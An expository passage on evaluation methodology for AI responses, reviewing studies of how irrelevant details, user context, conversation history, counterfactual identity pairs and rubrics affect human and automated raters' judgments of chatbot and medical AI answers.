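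Irrelevant details can also strengthen a judgment. Nisbett and colleagues had explained dilution by how closely a person resembles a category. A student who hardly studies looks like a typical poor student, but one who also plays tennis and keeps plants looks less typical. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, report two experiments that support this idea. Uninformative details weakened predictions when they made the person a poorer match for the category, but details that fitted the category better could remove or reverse the effect.

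Suppose a user asks an AI system how to open a locked door without a key, and a rater has to decide whether the system should have helped. A mention of choir practice might make the user seem less like a burglar, and a mention of a dark hooded jacket might make them seem more like one, though neither is much evidence of whose door it is. Irrelevant details like these may already have made some scores too extreme, so an evaluator can't correct for dilution by making every score slightly more extreme.

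### Sorting details before judging

Asking raters to separate useful details from useless ones before they score may not prevent dilution. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) reports three experiments, with 259 participants in total, in which explicit instructions to distinguish informative from uninformative items did not reduce dilution. The dilution disappeared only when participants actively removed the uninformative items before making their judgment.

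Kemmelmeier's instructions to separate useful from useless information did not appear to work. This fits with Meyvis and Janiszewski's finding that people could recognise information as irrelevant and still let it affect them. It is harder to reconcile with a purely conversational explanation, because such an instruction strongly implies that some of the information is useless, so participants should have stopped assuming that everything was relevant. However, the warning in Igou and Bless's experiment did appear to work.

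Averaging may explain why sorting details by relevance differs from removing the irrelevant ones. A person may call a detail irrelevant but still give it a small weight when forming an overall impression, while a detail that has been removed gets no weight.

Evaluators could adapt the procedure by letting raters strike out details on screen and showing them only the remaining text while they score. Recording what each rater struck out would also help explain disagreements. If one rater removes the wedding and another keeps it, the evaluator can see that they disagree about the scenario, not just about the quality of the response.

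The main danger is that a rater may strike out an important detail. Someone who doesn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact might remove the warfarin as background. A clinician could check the deletions, or the evaluator could lock certain details, though the rater would then know which ones matter.

Having the author remove the filler in advance would avoid this danger but could confuse raters. If the AI system answered the full message and congratulated the user on her sister's wedding, a rater who saw only the shortened message wouldn't know why. Raters would at least need access to the original. Kemmelmeier's participants judged from short lists of facts and had no response to compare with them, so his result cannot show how well removal would work here.

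### Judging good and bad conduct

Some evaluations ask raters whether an AI system behaved honestly, manipulated someone or caused harm. The dilution experiments closest to this task are in *The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025), which reports four studies with 2,535 participants in total. Participants read descriptions of morally good or bad actors and judged their character. When the descriptions also contained uninformative details, participants judged the good actors less favourably and the bad actors less harshly. The effect was more robust for bad actors.

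McHugh and Igou predicted that an irrelevant, ordinary detail would lead people to condemn a bad person less strongly because it makes that person a less typical example of a bad person. They found that the result was not due to such details making the wrongdoer seem more human and so attracting sympathy.

In evaluations of AI conduct, dilution is more worrying when it weakens negative judgments. A rater might judge a lie more leniently when the scenario also describes the assistant's routine work, such as booking a meeting room and correcting a spreadsheet. If one model's test scenarios contain more of these details than another's, its misconduct could look milder for that reason alone. Using the same scenarios for both models reduces the problem, but one model may still add more harmless detail to its responses than the other.

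McHugh and Igou asked about human character, and raters may not think of an AI system as having a character in the same sense. Their finding about sympathy may not apply to AI systems either, because everyday details could change whether raters see the system as a person, whereas a wrongdoer in a story is human from the start. To test this directly, researchers could keep the misconduct fixed, add ordinary details about the system to half the scenarios, and compare the ratings.

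### Automated judges

Replacing human raters with a language model may reduce the influence of filler, but the evidence is mixed. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested how adding irrelevant information affects automated judges that classify requests and responses as safe or unsafe. It measured the change in F1, a score that combines how many unsafe cases a judge catches with how often its warnings are correct. For most judges, the change was close to zero. Individual verdicts could still have changed, because new mistakes and new correct answers can cancel out in an overall score.

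*When to Stop Asking* (2026) covers a different task, in which language models judged whether a medical case contained enough information to determine an answer. Adding irrelevant text, averaging only about eight tokens (short pieces of text), did not change the correct answer. But with their reasoning mode off, all five models tended to treat the case with the extra text as the one whose answer could not be determined.

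Turning reasoning on greatly reduced the effect but did not always remove it. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, still showed it when irrelevant text made the cases about two or four times as long. More reasoning helped these models ignore filler, whereas the students who thought about Robert in more complex ways were more affected by it. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an evaluator who uses both human and model raters should test separately whether asking for more thought helps each.

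## Adding user context when chatbot answers are judged

If an author deletes every personal detail from a scenario to avoid filler, raters have to supply their own. Someone scoring an answer to "Is coffee good for you?" has to imagine who asked. One rater may picture a healthy student and another a man with high blood pressure, and an answer that praises coffee's antioxidants might suit only the student.

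Leaving details out can also hide the fact that should decide the score. If the headache scenario doesn't mention warfarin, even careful raters can't tell that ibuprofen is dangerous for this user. High agreement between raters offers little protection, because raters with similar backgrounds may all imagine the same ordinary user. The AI system lacks the missing details too, and if its answer suits the user the raters imagine, it will score well even if it would harm some of the people who ask that question.

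Questions like this are common in the datasets that developers use to test chatbots. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, took 3,580 queries from five such datasets and had a language model classify them. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some queries receiving more than one label. The researchers then tested what happens when people rating AI responses receive the missing context.

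### Writing the missing context

The context consisted of follow-up questions and answers, as if the chatbot had asked for details before responding. For the coffee query, a follow-up question might be whether the user has hypertension, with the answer yes. For someone making a first pumpkin pie, the questions covered dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available.

Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) first judged whether each query needed more context. All three answered yes for 1,881 queries. Each model wrote up to ten follow-up questions per query, with possible answers to each, and the researchers picked one model's list at random. The three models then voted on every question in that list, and the researchers kept only those that all three rated important, an average of 9.32 per query. Finally, GPT-4o chose one answer to each question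 so that the answers together described a consistent user.

The researchers asked 251 people to check the questions for a sample of 154 queries, with three people per query. A majority judged about 76% of the questions important. They also found about 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete. Nearly a quarter of the questions therefore lacked majority support from people, even though three models had voted for them unanimously. If the sample is typical, each user's context includes about two details of doubtful importance.

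Some of those details may still have been relevant, because the annotators judged whether a question was important, and the importance of a detail also depends on the answer. For example, dietary restrictions matter much more to a pie recipe if the user is vegan than if the user has no restrictions.

### Three settings, 2,700 ratings

Malaviya and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- In the standard setting, the models answer the bare query and the raters see no context.
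- In the second setting, the models answer the bare query but the raters see the context.
- In the third setting, both the models and the raters see the context.

Raters compared responses from three pairs of models that were current in 2024. They could prefer either response or call a tie, and had to explain their choice in writing. The researchers collected 2,700 ratings, with 100 queries per pair, three settings and three raters for each item.

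In the first two settings, the models wrote their responses without seeing any context, so any difference in ratings between those settings must come from the raters, not the responses. The third setting changes the responses as well, so a different result could mean that one model is better at using context, that raters judge differently when they have it, or both.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of ratings that matched the majority choice for each item. Averaged over the three pairs of models, agreement was 69% in the standard setting, 73% when only the raters saw the context and 75% when the models saw it too. When only the raters saw the context, and so judged the same responses as in the standard setting, the gain for each pair was between 2.7 and 5.3 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. The only significant gain among human raters was for Claude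 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B when the models also saw the context.

These percentages make agreement look higher than it was. If three people each tossed a coin to choose between two responses, they would average 75% on this measure, because at least two of them always match. The published agreement and win rates make it possible to work out how the groups of three raters split:

| Split among the three raters | No context | Only raters see context | Models and raters see context |
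|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 77 | 93 | 107 |
| Two agree | 170 | 175 | 161 |
| All three differ | 53 | 32 | 32 |
| Total items | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Without context, roughly 75 of the 300 groups were unanimous, about as many as coin tosses would produce, although the option of a tie makes unanimity by chance somewhat rarer. This supports the worry about missing context, since raters who had only the query often did not choose the same response. When raters saw the context, 16 more groups were unanimous and 21 fewer had three-way splits, in which one rater prefers each response and the third calls a tie.

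### Which model wins

Malaviya and colleagues report that context can reverse which of two models ranks higher. For human raters, this happened only when the models also received the context. The next table covers the two settings in which the models didn't receive it. Each cell gives the percentages of items that the first and second models won. The rest were ties.

| Models compared | Human raters, no context | Human raters, context | Automated judges, no context | Automated judges, context |
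|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 39–53 | 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 47–47 | 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 55–39 | 47–53 |

Human raters favored the same model in each of the three pairs, with or without user context. Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9 when context was added, but each figure comes from fewer than 100 items, so chance could easily produce a change of that size. Automated judges switched their preference in every pair, though they had rated Claude and Llama almost level without context.

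When the models also saw the context, GPT-4o led Gemini 1.5 Flash by 53% to 33% among human raters, and Gemma led Jamba by 49% to 34%. Both results reverse the standard ranking. Some models were probably better than others at adapting their answers to a user, but that is weak evidence of how a rater interprets a detail.

When human raters saw the context, ties between Claude and Llama also rose from 4% to 18%. Among automated judges, context reduced ties for all three pairs, from 6–8% to below 1%. The instructions given to the two groups may explain part of this difference.

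### A checklist that uses every detail

Raters who saw the context had to check whether each response satisfied each of the follow-up answers before they chose between the responses. With about nine answers and two responses, they made around 19 checks, and the researchers allowed seven minutes for the whole task. Raters in the standard setting gave an overall preference without making these checks.

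The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of context and a checklist. Raters who count ticks on the same checklist are likely to reach similar conclusions. The checklist also implies that every answer is a requirement, including answers to the quarter of questions that most annotators did not consider important. In Kemmelmeier's experiments, dilution disappeared when participants struck out uninformative items before judging. This checklist instead required raters to apply every detail before judging.

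The method for writing the questions made this more likely, because the researchers asked the language models for details that would be easy to check in a response. A preferred length is easy to check, but a user's anxiety or limited reading ability may matter more and be harder to check.

Suppose the follow-up answers in the headache scenario are that the user takes warfarin, wants a short reply, teaches at a primary school and has a wedding on Saturday. One response gives a long warning about bleeding and ignores everything else. The other approves the ibuprofen in two friendly sentences that mention the pupils and the wedding. The second response could put the user in hospital, even though it satisfies three of the four answers and the first satisfies only one.

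Human raters could prefer a response overall even if it satisfied fewer constraints. The automated judges had less freedom because they were instructed to choose the response that incorporated more of the constraints and gave the most relevant and complete answer. Small differences in the number of satisfied constraints could then decide the verdict, which would explain why these judges almost stopped declaring ties.

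Other results in the study are consistent with a checklist effect. Agreement was about 80% on items where one response satisfied more of the follow-up answers than the other. Malaviya and colleagues present this as human agreement, but the no-context figures they compare it with are identical to those for the automated judges, so it is unclear whose ratings the 80% figure describes.

The written explanations have a similar problem. GPT-4o sorted them into reasons about the surface of a response, such as style, tone and length, and reasons about its content, such as correctness and completeness. The share of surface reasons was 5 to 7 percentage points lower when raters had context. But the content category also included how well a response followed the context, which raters without context could not give as a reason. Some of those raters may have cared just as much about correctness but had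 fewer content reasons to give.

Researchers could separate the effect of the context from that of the checklist by adding a group of raters who see the context but have no checklist. Another group could complete the checklist after giving an overall preference. Researchers could also include a few context answers that are clearly filler and see whether raters take points off responses that ignore them. If evaluators want to keep the checks, they could first ask raters whether each context answer should change the response. A written rubric can also assign more weight to some details than others, for example, more to a user's warfarin use than to a wedding.

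### Ratings without the earlier conversation

The missing context is often the earlier part of a conversation. Evaluators sometimes show raters a single reply because reading long dialogues is slow and tiring. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) tested how this affects ratings. They showed crowd workers replies from 40 conversations about films, with zero, three or seven earlier messages.

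Three workers rated each reply for relevance and three for usefulness. Relevance was a yes-or-no judgment about whether a recommended film matched the user's request. Workers who rated usefulness used a three-point scale and also saw the user's next message, which often showed whether the user liked the suggestion.

The replies came from a dataset of conversations in which one person looked for a film and another recommended some. The instructions described these human-written replies as coming from a dialogue system, so the study is evidence about how raters use context when they believe they are judging a system. A modern chatbot's longer answer might give raters more clues about the missing request than these short messages did.

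Workers who saw no earlier messages rated more replies as relevant and more as useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that these workers had no evidence against the replies and made favourable assumptions about what the user had asked. If a user writes "Anything else like that?" and the reply names a film, a rater who can't see what "that" refers to has little reason to object. The guarantee of relevance, people's general expectation that a reply will fit the conversation, may also contribute.

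The researchers also tried three short substitutes for the earlier conversation. One was the first message in which the user stated a preference, which they found by searching for phrases such as "looking for". GPT-4 wrote the other two, a summary of the dialogue and a sentence describing the user's goal. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each version.

| What raters saw with the current exchange | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on usefulness |
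|---|---|---|
| No earlier messages | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first stated preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's description of the user's goal | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the conversation, but seeing seven earlier messages lowered their agreement about usefulness. Siro and colleagues attribute this drop to conflicting evidence. In some conversations, the reply recommended a film that the user had already mentioned, and the user then said they would watch it. The user's next message suggests that the reply was useful, but the earlier ones make it look redundant, so raters who saw both had to decide which mattered more.

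Context also changed the ratings themselves. Only about 15% of replies received the same final usefulness rating with seven earlier messages as with none. Random labels on a three-point scale would match about a third of the time if all three were equally common, so the context probably lowered ratings systematically rather than just adding noise.

The user's first stated preference, a single message, produced the highest agreement on both questions. A short piece of relevant context may help more than a long history in which raters have to find it themselves. But searching for the first preference worked well partly because users in this dataset rarely changed their preferences. In a medical conversation, the user might not mention warfarin until the fifth message, and a search for the opening request would miss it.

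Forty conversations are a small sample, and the researchers tested whether each kappa was better than chance, not whether the kappas differed from one another. They also had no ratings from the original users to compare with the workers' ratings. They warn that workers who saw the first stated preference may not always have chosen the most accurate usefulness rating, even though their agreement was high.

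### When an automated judge sees the user's profile

Automated judges can also give the same response very different scores when given more information about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They based their 48 questions on Reddit posts and included no personal details. One question asked how to decide between paying off debt and investing.

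People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile had 14 facts, including the client's age, income, debt, religion, health and social network. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made one another worse, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness.

OpenAI's o3 model then scored the safety of each response from 1 to 7, with and without a profile. Adding the profile lowered the average for highly vulnerable clients from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients with medium vulnerability, the health scores fell by about one point, while the financial scores hardly changed. Scores for clients with low vulnerability stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

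The responses were the same with and without the extra information, as in the second setting of *Contextualized Evaluations*, so the change came from the judge. This supports giving the judge context, because without a profile the judge would approve advice that it rates as risky for the people most likely to be harmed.

But this judge also had a checklist, which required it to discuss the client's finances, family, health, education, location and identity in turn when scoring with a profile. Under identity, it had to say what "additional vulnerabilities or barriers" the client faced, which assumes there are some. A response could get the highest score for safeguards only if it addressed all of the client's constraints, although the models had known nothing about the client.

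The judge evidently reacted to what the facts said, since a penalty for every unused detail would also have lowered scores for low-vulnerability profiles. Those profiles covered the same 14 facts, and responses ignored them too, but the scores didn't fall. The checklist may still have made the drop for vulnerable clients larger by leading the judge to treat facts of doubtful relevance as risks. Kempermann and colleagues advise caution about the exact numbers, which depend on the instructions, the scale and the choice of judge.

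Scores based on a user's full profile measure how safe the advice is for that user, which is different from how well the AI system behaved. Advice to start investing could be dangerous for a client with gambling debts, even if the system couldn't have known about them. Evaluators should use the whole profile to judge whether the advice is safe for that client, but to judge whether the system acted sensibly, they should consider what it could have known and whether it should have asked for more information before giving advice. Raters who see details hidden from the system need to know which of these they are judging.

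In a second experiment, the researchers put one, three or five facts from the profile into the user's question. The average score for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score the judge gave without a profile. The models could use the facts to improve their advice, but the judge still had more information about the client than they did.

The researchers chose the facts by asking professionals to rank all 14 by their relevance to safe advice, and asking regular chatbot users which ones they would be most likely to mention. On average, the two top-five lists shared 4.5 facts for health topics and 3.75 for financial ones, while two random lists of five would share fewer than two. Ordinary users may therefore have a good sense of which details matter to a question about their own lives. The overlap doesn't show that they would sort another person's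 details equally well while scoring a response, and what people mention in a real conversation may differ from what they said they would.

### When the context is irrelevant

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* found that irrelevant information barely changed most automated judges' overall performance. This result seems to conflict with the other study's, but the two studies supplied very different kinds of context. In this one, 13 judges had to decide whether a request was safe, and many of the requests contained new slang or local references. The context was an explanation of the unfamiliar term. The researchers made it irrelevant by shuffling the explanations so that they no longer matched the requests.

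The correct explanations raised the judges' F1 scores by an average of 0.06 on 194 English prompts about events and slang from after July 2024. They did not consistently help on 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, probably because most judges already understood the terms. On the multilingual prompts, judges given an explanation kept the same verdict more than 70% of the time, whether or not the explanation was relevant. Judges were most likely to change a verdict when the prompt contained rare words, so they appear to have relied on new information mainly when they knew little about the subject.

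A judge can easily dismiss a mismatched explanation because it concerns a word that appears nowhere in the request. The same judge could still give too much weight to details such as a wedding or a job, because they are about the person asking.

Safety judges can also ignore relevant details. *Safe for Whom?* cites work by In and colleagues, who found that common safety judges often missed dangers to a particular user even when given that user's profile. The paper's own o3 judge responded strongly to profiles, but its instructions made it examine them category by category. A judge with shorter instructions might respond much less.

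Instructions don't always work either. When the researchers changed the definition of unsafe content, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, although the new definitions required them to change more than 15%. The researchers did not test instructions about filler details, but an evaluator who tells an automated judge to disregard a detail such as the wedding should check that it does.

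### Why people may react differently

Neither study of automated judges compared them with human raters who saw the same context. Kempermann and colleagues explain that this would have required clinicians and financial advisers with enough training to score consistently. The fall from 5 to 3 could therefore be larger or smaller than the change experts would make. A clinician might see that a client's religion is irrelevant to a question about weight loss, or might know of a danger that the judge missed.

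*Contextualized Evaluations* gave people and automated judges the same kind of context. When the responses stayed fixed, only the automated judges' rankings reversed. Differences in their instructions may explain part of this. The automated results also covered all 1,881 queries, while the human results covered only 100 queries per pair.

In a more direct comparison from the same paper, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's ordinary answers would be to people of different ages, cultures and economic circumstances, and human raters did the same for 75 of the queries. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for economic circumstances. Income, debt and savings were among the main facts in the vulnerability profiles, so people might disagree considerably with an automated judge about those clients.

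Human raters also carry impressions from one item to the next. A rater who has just read about a dangerous drug combination may look for another in the next scenario. Raters may pay less attention after an hour of rating. An automated judge that receives each item separately doesn't remember earlier items or get tired, so testing it with irrelevant context can't show how much a human rater's response to such context will change over a long session.

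Language models sometimes infer more from a detail than people do. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, gave people and models short scenes and asked what a speaker meant by a question. In one scene, a parent who has ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, whether the child could turn the volume down. People took this as a request to lower the volume, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music.

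On 400 difficult scenes, most of the models chose the human consensus about 60% of the time, while individual people chose it nearly 90% of the time. The gap is partly due to how Arai and Ren selected the scenes. They kept only scenes on which at least four of five people agreed, and favoured those on which models had disagreed with people. People can overread details too, as some of the students who judged Robert did. Evaluators therefore have to test human raters to learn how they treat a detail.

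## Health questions that differ in one identity detail

Evaluators can show raters two versions of a scenario that differ in one detail and ask whether the detail matters. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, using medical questions that differed in details such as the patient's race, sex or location. Raters first said whether the ideal answer should change between the versions, then compared an AI system's answers to both and looked for bias.

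The study tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model that Google introduced in 2023. The amount of bias in the model's answers is weak evidence about current systems, but the study remains useful because its raters judged AI responses and recorded what they thought of the changed detail.

### How the researchers made the pairs

The researchers wrote one set of pairs by hand. They inserted different races, sexes, genders, locations or additional illnesses into eight question templates to produce 45 questions. They then paired questions from the same template, which gave 123 pairs.

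For a second set, Med-PaLM 2 wrote 815 variations on 20 templates, and automated filters removed implausible patients and pairs that differed too much. The researchers then kept five versions per template. Five versions form ten pairs, so this set had 200 pairs.

Some pairs change more than one detail. In one pair, a White woman and a Black man ask about reducing their risk of breast cancer. A rater who says the ideal answers differ is probably thinking of sex, since the disease is much rarer in men, but the rating doesn't show whether the rater thinks race matters too. A strict counterfactual pair would change only race or only sex.

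Eleven physicians and nine health equity experts rated the pairs. Health equity concerns unfair and avoidable differences in health between groups of people. The health equity experts had backgrounds in fields such as social work and epidemiology, and five also had medical training. Three physicians and three health equity experts judged each handwritten pair, while the other pairs each had one rater of each kind.

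### Asking about relevance before quality

The rubric has three questions, in this order:

1. Do the ideal answers to the two questions differ? Raters choose yes, no or unsure.
2. How do the actual answers differ in content, syntax and structure? The four options run from nearly identical to significantly different.
3. Do the questions and answers, taken together, indicate bias? Raters who say yes also choose the kinds of bias, such as stereotyping or withholding information.

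Raters need the question about ideal answers because it gives them a standard for judging a difference between the actual ones. For example, doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from a blood test and facts such as age and sex. Some older formulas also adjust the result for Black patients, but the newer, recommended ones don't use race. If two versions of a question about this calculation differ only in the patient's race, the ideal answers are the same.

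But location can matter a great deal. Pfohl and colleagues describe an imaginary patient near Sarh, a city in Chad, who fetches water from a stream and has a fever, an itchy rash and a burning swelling on the leg. These facts suggest Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water. If the same patient lived in Manhattan, a doctor would consider other causes first.

| What changes | The system gives the same answer twice | The system gives different answers |
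|---|---|---|
| Race, in the kidney question | Correct if it recommends a current formula | Possible bias |
| Location, in the leg question | Probably wrong for one patient | Correct if each answer suits its patient |

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example of an easily measured error. The correct starting dose of heparin, a blood thinner, is 1,500 units for a 50 kg patient and 3,000 units for a 100 kg patient. A system that answered 1,500 units for both would give the heavier patient half the required dose.

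In another case from the same paper, a model tried to alter the correct answer by changing a 24-year-old patient with diarrhoea from a man to a woman, but the answer stayed the same. An automated judge still gave the change 5 out of 5 for plausibility. A realistic change can be irrelevant, so evaluators need to ask about realism and relevance separately.

Asking about relevance works only if raters know the medicine. Pfohl and colleagues also tested nine questions about racial misconceptions. Five physicians and five equity experts rated each answer on its own. Most raters did not report bias in answers that recommended kidney formulas with a racial adjustment. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a misconception about racial differences in skin thickness, only one rater in each group noticed. A physician who had learned the older kidney formula might sincerely say that the ideal answers differ by race,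 and then approve an outdated answer.

### How often raters thought the detail mattered

According to the preprint of the toolbox paper, physicians said the ideal answers should differ in 57% of cases, and equity experts said so in 68%. The researchers deliberately included both relevant and irrelevant changes, so these figures don't show how often identity matters in medicine generally.

The two groups may have had different ideas of an ideal answer. A physician might look only for correct clinical advice, while an equity expert might also want the answer to tell a patient from a poorly served group about obstacles to getting care. Pfohl and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, raters need to know what the answer is meant to do to judge which details are relevant.

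The final paper reports agreement within each group for 102 of the handwritten pairs, using Krippendorff's alpha and Randolph's kappa. Randolph's kappa uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but sets chance agreement, Pₑ, to 1/k, where k is the number of available options. The share of comparisons in which two raters chose the same option can therefore be calculated from the published kappas, with k set to three for the ideal answers, four for the actual answers and two for bias.

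| Question | Physicians, same option | Physicians, alpha | Equity experts, same option | Equity experts, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the ideal answers differ? | 64% | 0.28 | 50% | −0.07 |
| How do the actual answers differ? | 44% | 0.22 | 35% | 0.03 |
| Do the answers indicate bias? | 75% | −0.11 | 73% | 0.11 |

Physicians agreed somewhat more than chance about whether the ideal answers should differ, but equity experts did not. The experts therefore disagreed about the scenario before they judged the system's responses. If they had given only a quality score, an evaluator could easily have mistaken this for disagreement about the responses.

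Physicians agreed on bias 75% of the time, which is slightly less than chance, so their alpha is negative. They reported bias in only about 13% of ratings, and raters who reported it at random at that rate would agree about 78% of the time. The physicians mostly agreed that there was no bias, and when one reported bias, the others usually didn't.

Two raters can also agree about what the system wrote but disagree about bias because only one of them thinks the identity detail matters. When raters thought both questions in a pair had the same ideal answer, they reported more bias if the system's answers differed, as expected from the rubric's design. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the bias they reported depended much less on how similar the actual answers were. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that the rubric needs more work for these cases.

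Raters use the rubric to judge whether the ideal answers differ, but not how. This is likely to be a problem because a system's answers could differ in the wrong way. For example, it could mention Guinea worm to the patient in Manhattan but not to the patient in Chad. If raters also wrote one sentence about what should change, evaluators could check the answers against it.

The agreement figures are also less certain than they would be with 102 independent pairs, because many pairs share a template. A rater who thinks race matters to one question about kidneys will probably say the same for its other versions. The confidence intervals don't account for this. The researchers warn against treating disagreement as proof of poor ratings, since raters' comments often reflected different perspectives.

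### Seeing both versions together

A rater who sees two questions that differ only in the patient's race can guess what the researchers are studying. In the Illinois experiment with lawyers and engineers, students gave more weight to whatever changed from one question to the next. Raters who see a pair side by side may also give more weight to the detail that differs.

Raters could also react in the opposite way. The rubric's last question mentions race and gender as examples of where bias may occur, so a rater who wants to seem fair may say that race shouldn't matter even when it does. The toolbox study can't show which reaction was more common, because no group judged the relevance of the same details without seeing a comparison.

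In most evaluations, a rater sees only one version of a question. Someone comparing a headache patient on warfarin with one on no medicines would almost certainly notice the warfarin, but a rater who skims a single version might miss it. Paired ratings therefore show what people think of a detail once they have noticed it, but not how often they would notice it or how much it would affect an ordinary score.

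Pfohl and colleagues report a partial comparison, because raters also judged the answers to the handwritten questions one at a time. Physicians reported bias in 27% of single answers and 13% of pairs, and equity experts in 30% and 18%. Raters therefore did not report bias more often overall when they saw both versions. But the two tasks differ, and a rater may object to a stereotype in a single answer yet see no unequal treatment when both answers contain it.

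Evaluators can't simply reconstruct judgments of paired answers from ratings of single answers. Physicians reported bias in exactly one of the two answers in 38% of handwritten pairs, but the expected share would be about 39% (2 × 0.27 × 0.73) if they had reported bias in 27% of answers at random. Only one physician rated each of these answers, so differences between raters or inconsistency, rather than unequal treatment, could have produced much of the 38%.

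A rater who sees that a system gave two patients different advice may be persuaded that the ideal advice differs too. Evaluators could reduce this influence by asking whether the identity detail is relevant before they show the answers. The published rubric puts that question first but includes no instruction to hide the answers until raters have responded.

Evaluators could also show people a single version and ask which details are relevant. For *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), physicians read medical questions and marked the shortest clinically decisive phrases, such as "prolonged labor". The researchers then changed the patients' pronouns while keeping those phrases fixed. They were testing language models, but the marking method would also suit studies of raters. A clinician who marks "warfarin" after reading only one version has recognised its importance without a contrast to draw attention to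 it. But searching for decisive phrases probably makes people read more carefully than they would when scoring, so evaluators would still need separate groups to score each version to measure how the changed detail affects scores.

### The same rubric in palliative care

In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025) used the same rubric with three palliative care physicians, two in Montreal and one in London. Palliative care aims to relieve the suffering of people with serious illnesses. The physicians compared GPT-4o's answers to 84 pairs of questions that differed in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis, or in several of these.

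In 91% of ratings, the physicians said the ideal answers should not differ, while both groups in the toolbox study usually said they should. The choice of pairs probably explains much of this gap. Akhras and colleagues designed their pairs around counterfactual fairness, the principle that changing a protected characteristic such as ethnicity should not change the outcome. Their physicians also attended a session to make their grading more uniform, which may have encouraged the same view.

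One pair asks whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain who is either 30 or 90 years old. Both patients need pain relief, so a rater who thinks only about whether to prescribe will say the ideal answers are the same. But a 90-year-old often needs a lower starting dose, so a rater who expects advice on dosing may say the answers differ. Whether age matters depends on how detailed the ideal answer should be, which the question doesn't specify.

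Alpha for the question about ideal answers was only 0.08, but two physicians must have agreed roughly 85% of the time, because 91% of ratings were "the same." The toolbox study's equity experts also had an alpha near zero, but they agreed only about half the time. The palliative care physicians agreed that identity rarely mattered but not on the exceptions, so an evaluator couldn't use their ratings to decide which pairs contain a relevant detail.

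The physicians also tolerated many differences that they thought unnecessary. They said the content of GPT-4o's answers differed in about 56% of ratings, but reported bias in only 26%. They allowed for different ideal answers in at most 9% of ratings, so in at least 21% they must have seen an unnecessary difference without calling it bias. Some of these differences may have been harmless, because a small change in wording can alter a language model's answer. To see how much variation to expect, evaluators could include pairs that differ only in a clear filler detail, such as whether a patient's sister gets married on Saturday or Sunday.

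Verdicts on bias depended heavily on the rater. For pairs that differed in age, one physician reported bias in half, another in 8% and the third in none. Across all 84 pairs, at least one physician reported bias in 57%, but a majority did so in only 15%. Publishing only the majority result would hide most of the disagreement.

Other recent studies that change patient details don't show whether raters agree about the relevance of those details. In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, two reviewers judged whether each response was appropriate, and a third settled any disagreement. This gives each response a usable label, but readers can't tell from the label whether the reviewers had disagreed about the patient's identity or about something else.

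Researchers can avoid human judgments of relevance when a case has a known diagnosis. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports tests of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. The models' accuracy sometimes differed significantly between groups, so unequal performance has persisted in models newer than Med-PaLM 2. This method works for diagnosis, but advice on pain relief or heart transplants often has no single correct answer.

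Clinicians may also respond to a changed detail differently when they make the decision themselves. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians and language models chose treatments for the same cases. Changing the patient's gender or the writing style altered the models' choices more than the clinicians'. But when a language model summarised a case, only the clinicians' choices shifted. These clinicians were not rating AI responses, but their results suggest that anyone making counterfactual pairs should keep the rest of the text the same, because rewriting it could affect raters more than the identity detail does.

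## Written rubrics in mental health and advice evaluations

The palliative care physicians had to decide for themselves whether an ideal answer about opioids should cover dosing, and the patient's age mattered only if dosing was included. Evaluators can make decisions like this in advance and write them into a rubric. Two studies from 2026 gave detailed rubrics to people scoring AI responses. Three psychiatrists who scored mental health responses agreed poorly, while two members of the public who scored everyday advice agreed closely.

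### Three psychiatrists and eight scales

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI responses to imaginary users. The researchers wrote 90 prompts about ten risks, such as a response supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion. For each risk, they used three levels of symptom severity and three levels of how directly the user described the symptoms. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered all 90 prompts.

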